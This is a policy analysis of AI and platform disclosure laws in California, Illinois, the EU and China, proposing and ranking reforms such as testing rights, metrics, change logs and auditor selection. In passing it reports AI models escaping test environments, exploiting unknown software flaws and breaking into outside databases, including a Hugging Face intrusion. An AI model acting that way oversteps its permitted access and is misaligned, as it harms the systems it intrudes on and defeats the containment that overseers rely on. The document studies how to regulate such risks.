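Supporters have urged patience from the start. A month after SB 53 took effect, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, said it was too soon to judge the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*. After the Hugging Face incident, he told KQED that the law was still strong but the work was not finished. He also believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident, which is plausible but impossible to test.

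AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi and colleagues make a similar case, describing SB 53 as a first step that should generate evidence for later policy. They report that during the first year, models exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases, dangers that had previously been hypothetical. They also conclude that California needs to build its capacity to evaluate models and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

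It is reasonable to be patient about enforcement. The Commission took 24 months to fine X over duties fairly easy to check, and the Attorney General has had only ten months to consider a disputed clause about GPT-5.3-Codex. He may be investigating it now. Developers may also write more carefully after a court first interprets a framework.

Unless the legislature changes SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, a model that broke into another company next year without hurting anyone would raise the same doubts as in July. Newsom's office told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated", and OpenAI's request gives legislators an unusual opportunity to do so, because the company once opposed the law and now wants it to cover more.

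The Office of Emergency Services must publish its first yearly summary of incidents in 2027. The office has already decided that the best-known incident does not count, so if the summary lists no incidents, readers will not know whether 2026 was a safe year.

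## Design changes that would make disclosures more useful

California may change its disclosure law before the first incident summary comes out. On 18 November 2026, Governor Newsom released recommendations that a state agency had written with advice from four outside experts. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes the proposals, which would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and widen incident reporting. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office.

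These recommendations mostly add outside checks. Researchers and lawyers have also proposed changes to what companies must write.

### Rewriting a vague sentence

TikTok wrote in its 2025 risk report that it spaces out similar videos to limit rabbit holes, and that it adjusts its risk tolerance as new information arrives. An official could hardly prove either statement false. A version that an official could check and act on might read as follows, with invented figures:

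1. "A concentrated run is five or more videos about dieting, depression or self-harm among 20 consecutive recommendations."
2. "In June, 0.8 per cent of 50 million sessions by EU users under 18 contained a concentrated run. In the month before we began spacing videos out, the figure was 2 per cent."
3. "We will keep the session logs for three years, along with the error rate of the software that sorts videos by subject."
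4. "If the figure exceeds 1 per cent in any month, we will stop recommending these subjects to users under 18 within 14 days and tell the Commission."

Officials would learn that about 400,000 sessions contained a run, compared with the million expected at the old rate. They could repeat the calculation from the logs or watch what test accounts receive. If July's figure were 1.3 per cent, they would know what TikTok had promised to do and by when. They could also decide that a limit of 1 per cent is too lenient.

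The comparison with an earlier month is imperfect because other things may have changed too. A control group would give a more reliable comparison but would leave some children without the safeguard. Introducing the safeguard in one country a few weeks before another would be a compromise.

The same approach works for the other regimes, again with invented figures.

| Document | Vague version | Version an official could use |
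|---|---|---|
| Chinese algorithm filing | "Recommendations include a certain portion of unfamiliar content." | "At least 10 of every 100 recommended videos come from categories that made up under 1 per cent of the user's viewing in the past 30 days. June's average was 12. If a monthly average falls below 10, we will tell the CAC within ten working days and restore it within thirty." |
| Californian safety framework | "We may solicit input from outside assessors." | "Before we deploy a model above our second cyber threshold, an outside team will try 500 attacks on its safeguards. If more than five succeed, we will delay deployment until a new test brings the number down to five. The model report will name the team and give both results." |

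### Templates for each type of system

Companies are unlikely to write like this unless a form calls for it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute wants platforms to get clear guidance on which methods and measures of risk to use. Ziosi and colleagues say the level of detail in safety frameworks is one of the early choices that will shape how California manages risk for years.

A regulator could write separate templates for marketplaces, video apps and frontier models. Officials would then see at once which questions a company had skipped and could compare similar services.

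Templates could also reveal risks that no single company can see. In *What to Do with the Long-Awaited DSA Systemic Risk Assessments*, Broughton Micova and Enstone (2024) point out that several platforms may send moderation work to the same contractor, and several marketplaces may depend on the same large sellers. If every report had a field for main suppliers, officials could sort the answers to find suppliers that companies share.

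Official guidance has a mixed record so far. Most platforms compared their practices with the Commission's guidelines on minors within a year, but its election guidelines did not produce measured results. China already has seven self-assessment templates, but outsiders can't see how companies fill them in. A template probably gets companies to cover a subject, but it needs fields for numbers if regulators also want evidence.

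A template takes little effort to write, but a rigid one could miss new risks. Broughton Micova and Enstone expect companies to concentrate on what they control most, such as enforcing their own terms of use, and badly chosen questions would encourage that. Ending the template with an open question would help a little.

### Metrics with baselines and denominators

Readers of the EU risk reports found long lists of tools and almost no results. To fix this, the Knight-Georgetown Institute proposes consistent measures of harm, user surveys, and the combined results of companies' product experiments. It also wants reviewers to see product teams' main goals, so they can tell whether growth targets conflict with reducing risk.

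Platforms may already have much of this information. Snap and Instagram survey their users. The institute also cites documents from American lawsuits showing that TikTok's teams expected time-management tools to have little impact on harmful use. TikTok's first risk report and the audit both described such a tool but included no assessment of whether it worked. A required metric would have made this omission obvious.

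There is good but indirect evidence that metrics make disclosures more useful. Auditors and academics found most of their definite discrepancies where companies had published figures, because outsiders can check them.

No regulator has yet required platforms to measure harm in a standard way. The EU's reporting templates for moderation count the actions platforms took on content, which is a weak indicator of how much harmful content people still saw. The Knight-Georgetown Institute doubts that platforms can develop comparable measures on their own. Regulators and researchers would therefore have to help develop them, and a poor measure could mislead officials for years.

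### Numerical thresholds for frontier models

Frontier developers rarely state how much risk they will accept. Stelling and colleagues recommend that developers set that level first and derive two indicators from it. A key risk indicator, such as a score on a hacking test, shows when a model has become dangerous. A key control indicator shows whether the safeguards are good enough for a model that has reached that score.

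Suppose a developer will accept one successful major cyberattack through its model per 100 years, or 0.01 a year. It estimates that without safeguards, criminals would make 50 serious attempts a year and succeed in one out of ten, or five successes a year. To reduce that to 0.01, the safeguards must stop 99.8 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. This percentage becomes the control indicator.

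Nobody has good data for either estimate, though. If criminals made 500 attempts, the safeguards would have to stop 99.98 per cent of them. Stelling and colleagues recommend safety margins because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, but a margin does not help much when an estimate may be wrong by a factor of ten. Officials could at least see the guess and challenge it.

There is little evidence on how well numerical limits work. xAI's limit on lying narrowed the argument over its coding model, but the company still released the model. Newsom's recommendations would have the state set baseline standards, whereas AEI argues that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules. A law could instead require each developer to set its own numerical limit. The DSA audits revealed Facebook's threshold for suspending users in roughly this way, and officials can now criticise it.

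### A separate entry for each version

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry on China's public list, so officials can't tell from it which model was tested. A better list would give each version its own entry, with its date, the main changes and a link to new test results. Companies could report small fixes in one line and repeat the full assessment only after a large change.

It is hard to define how large a change in a model should trigger a new assessment. Google promised new evaluations after a "material" increase in performance, and people disagreed about whether an update required them. A regulator could choose a few standard tests and require a new assessment when any score rises by, say, ten percentage points. This rule would miss dangerous changes that the tests do not measure.

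California already requires a new model report after a substantial modification, and Illinois will require large developers to publish theirs in a machine-readable format, according to Latham & Watkins. A machine-readable format would spare officials the sorting that outside researchers had to do with the CAC's Word documents. Nobody has shown that entries for each version lead to better decisions, but they would take little extra work once a company keeps its own record of versions.

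### Records, change logs and complete copies

Officials can't check a figure after the company has deleted the data behind it. The DSA and SB 53 already require companies to keep some documents, and Illinois requires developers to keep the full audit report for as long as they deploy a frontier model, plus five years. A stronger rule would cover the test logs and calculations behind every published result.

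Keeping evidence is among the best-supported changes. The Commission cited internal data and documents in four of its seven main cases about systemic risk and minors, and Anthropic could find three past intrusions only because it still had its test logs. But storage costs money, logs can contain users' private information, and staff may write less down if they expect an investigator to read it.

Change logs would take much less work. Stelling and colleagues recommend them in response to the unexplained deletions at xAI and Google DeepMind. California and Illinois already require companies to justify material changes to a framework. Anthropic's marked-up versions make changes easy to find, but they also show that a company can give a reason too vague to judge. A useful entry would give the old and new wording, the evidence that prompted the change, and whether the new rule is stricter.

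A third protection is to give the regulator a complete copy alongside the redacted public one. The EU requires this, but California does not. In Illinois, even the state gets only the redacted audit report, so the auditor may see passages that enforcement officials do not.

X's unpublished table of moderation rates by language suggests that complete copies can contain useful facts. But these copies cannot replace public documents, since outsiders started the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex by comparing two published texts. A state office that held complete copies would also be an attractive target for hackers, because it would have details of every leading model's safeguards.

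### Who sets the criteria and who picks the auditor

Reformers disagree about how to stop auditors from simply accepting a company's definitions, as EY did with Meta's. The audit firms want official criteria, while Holznagel wants auditors to interpret the law themselves and test more. He suggests the Commission could investigate poor audits as breaches of the DSA, question an auditor's qualifications, support voluntary standards or revise its audit rules.

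FTI's work on X supports Holznagel in part. To check whether X's terms were easy to understand, FTI applied readability tests and disclosed its benchmark without waiting for an official one. Other firms were free to do the same but mostly did not. Official minimum criteria would make this failure harder to excuse, provided auditors could still exceed them.

California is moving in this direction. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a system for certifying independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) describes standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. According to a California Assembly analysis, the plan at the bill stage was for a state commission to write two sets of criteria, one for compliance with the law and another for safety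 well above the legal minimum, and to develop procedures for suspending auditors. Neither system has produced results yet.

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* rated SB 53's treatment of accountability "vague", partly because the law does not require audits.

Official criteria would not stop a company from replacing a critical auditor, as X did after FTI's report. A regulator could prevent this by assigning auditors from an approved list and paying them from a fund that all the companies pay into. None of the regimes covered here does so. Even in Illinois, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* (Johnson, 2026) reports that more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators.

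Having a regulator assign auditors only works if there are enough qualified ones. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage in Illinois because accounting firms may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. If only three firms qualify, the regulator has little more choice of auditor than a company would.

### Rights to test

Direct tests have produced clearer new information than any other check. Test purchases revealed Temu's dangerous chargers, officials found weaknesses in how TikTok spaces videos, and the British tests showed how long an AI cyberattack took and what it cost. The companies' public disclosures included none of these facts.

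The CAC and the EU's AI Office can already test models, but SB 53 does not give California that power. Newsom's recommendations would require independent testing at every stage, and his advisers considered placing evaluators inside the companies.

Some tests need no special access. Holznagel cites testing under a German law on online hate speech, in which testers sent platforms large numbers of reports and observed how they responded. The same method would measure how often a platform ignores reports of illegal content, and EY could have used it on Facebook instead of describing the inspection of one submission.

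Running a test can be cheap, but designing a good one requires experts, who are scarce. Companies also worry about giving outsiders access to unreleased models. Illinois lets developers require that auditors work on the developer's premises and not copy documents. The same restrictions would work for outside testers. They are reasonable for protecting model weights, but a company should not be able to use them to choose the test questions.

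### Deciding in advance what a result will lead to

A test result has limited use if nobody has decided how to respond to it. The rewritten TikTok statement commits the company to an action when a figure passes 1 per cent. Regulators could make similar commitments. For example, the Commission could announce that it will run its own test whenever a platform's estimate of harmful content doubles within a year.

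China comes closest to this, since a model cannot launch there unless its answers satisfy officials. California's proposed shutdown power is much less definite. According to *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026), it would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Officials would still have to decide what counts as going wrong, probably during an emergency.

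Fixed triggers can force a regulator to act on a misleading number. A trigger that starts an inquiry is safer than one that imposes a penalty, because officials can drop the inquiry if the result has an innocent explanation.

### Incidents and deadlines

State officials read California's reporting rules as not covering the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI, Newsom's advisers, and Ziosi and colleagues all want the government to receive more information about serious incidents. A report could have a second part, due a month later, in which the company explains which section of its framework or risk assessment was wrong and how it has changed that section. The regulator could also ask other developers to search their logs for the same fault. Anthropic's voluntary search after OpenAI's announcement is encouraging evidence, but it is only one case.

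More reports would mean more work. The governor's office counts dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited flaws elsewhere. Ziosi and colleagues say California needs to decide early how to sort incident information.

Shorter deadlines would reduce the long wait before the public can read the EU's risk reports. The Commission could ask platforms to publish the risk report immediately and the audit later. This would help researchers but barely speed up enforcement, since most of the enforcement delay came from the investigations.

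Nobody can say yet whether the 72-hour limit for reporting incidents in New York and Illinois will produce better reports than California's 15-day limit, because neither is in force. A company may know very little after three days, so a short first notice followed by a full account makes more sense than requiring everything by one early deadline. Developers also need time for testing, which is why Anthropic lengthened the interval between its evaluations.

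### Staff who can use the reports

All these changes would give officials more to read, and neither California's office nor the CAC has shown that it has enough staff. Ziosi and colleagues want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

The British institute's tests and the Commission's TikTok investigation show what a specialised team can do, but they don't prove that a larger staff would get more out of ordinary reports. Illinois will charge large developers fees to cover administrative costs, which may help with salaries, although AI companies can still pay more. Experts who move between companies and regulators bring useful knowledge, but officials who hope to work for a developer may be reluctant to offend it.

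Broughton Micova and Enstone suggest that officials and researchers compare the reports of similar services and use any gaps they find to decide which data to request. A small team could do this every year without investigating every company.

### What precise disclosures cost

A state can enforce a developer's promise to delay a model after more than five successful attacks, but not a statement that the developer "may" consult outsiders. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. It advises developers to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep some communications with lawyers out of court. More auditing could therefore lead companies to put less in writing, or to keep their records where regulators cannot read them.

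Regulators can counter this by penalizing vagueness too, as the Commission did when it fined Temu for relying on general information. They can also set lower penalties for companies that promptly report their own breaches and keep high ones for concealment. Illinois requires the auditor to list and explain each material deviation from the law, which at least lets officials distinguish an honest mistake from a breach the company ignored.

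Companies can also game fixed metrics. Under the rewritten TikTok statement, a feed could show four distressing videos in every 20 for hours without containing a concentrated run of five. TikTok would report zero runs, although a fifth of the feed was distressing. A second metric for the total share of such videos would reveal this, and unannounced tests would expose some tricks that neither metric covers. Regulators should still keep a few measures unchanged from year to year, because otherwise nobody can tell whether things have improved.

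Publishing disclosures can also help attackers. A developer can safely say how many of 500 test attacks succeeded, but it should share the successful methods only with people who need them to check the result.

The burden on small firms depends on who has to comply. A $1 million audit would take 0.2 per cent of revenue from a company earning $500 million, but 10 per cent from one earning $10 million. The heaviest duties in the American laws apply only to the larger company, but a small developer could also release a dangerous model. In China, three-quarters of the organisations on the register have a single entry. The CAC already collects user numbers, so it could ask for detailed metrics only from services with many users.

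Consistent rules across jurisdictions would reduce costs for everyone. Latham & Watkins expect compliance programmes built for California and New York to meet most of Illinois's requirements with only modest changes. Illinois can also accept compliance with a federal standard if its emergency management agency finds the standard substantially equivalent.

### Ranking the changes by evidence

The list below ranks the changes by how well experience in these regimes supports them, from strongest to weakest. Adjacent changes have similar support, and an expensive reform needs better evidence than an inexpensive one.

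| Rank | Change | Best evidence | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rights to test | Tests of Temu, TikTok and OpenAI's models added facts missing from public disclosures | Chinese results are secret |
| 2 | Evidence kept for inspection | Internal documents in Commission cases; Anthropic's search of old logs | No comparison with companies that kept less |
| 3 | Metrics with baselines and denominators | Auditors and academics found discrepancies in published figures | No regulator requires standard measures of harm |
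| 4 | Change logs with reasons | Readers could follow Anthropic's changes more easily than xAI's | Reasons can be empty |
| 5 | Regulators with technical staff | British tests and the TikTok investigation | Little evidence about routine reports |
| 6 | Templates by type of system | Wider coverage after the guidelines on minors | Election guidelines brought no measured results |
| 7 | Complete confidential copy | X's unpublished moderation table | Officials rarely reveal how they use such copies |
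| 8 | Updates after incidents | Anthropic's search after OpenAI's disclosure | One episode, and voluntary |
| 9 | Numerical thresholds | xAI's limit narrowed a dispute | The limit did not stop the release |
| 10 | Actions fixed in advance | China's control over launches | No public record of results and decisions |
| 11 | Audit criteria set by the regulator | Auditors judge clear deadlines more firmly than vague duties | Untested for systemic or catastrophic risk |
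| 12 | Shorter deadlines | Late publication in the EU | Untested: the 72-hour rules have not begun |
| 13 | Entries for each model version | Gaps in China's list | Untested as an aid to decisions |
| 14 | Auditors not chosen by the company | X's change of auditor shows the problem | Untested in any of these regimes |

Change logs and entries for each version take little effort, so modest evidence is enough to justify adopting them. Assigning auditors would be a larger step. It ranks last because none of these regulators has tried it, but it could matter more than several of the changes ranked above it.
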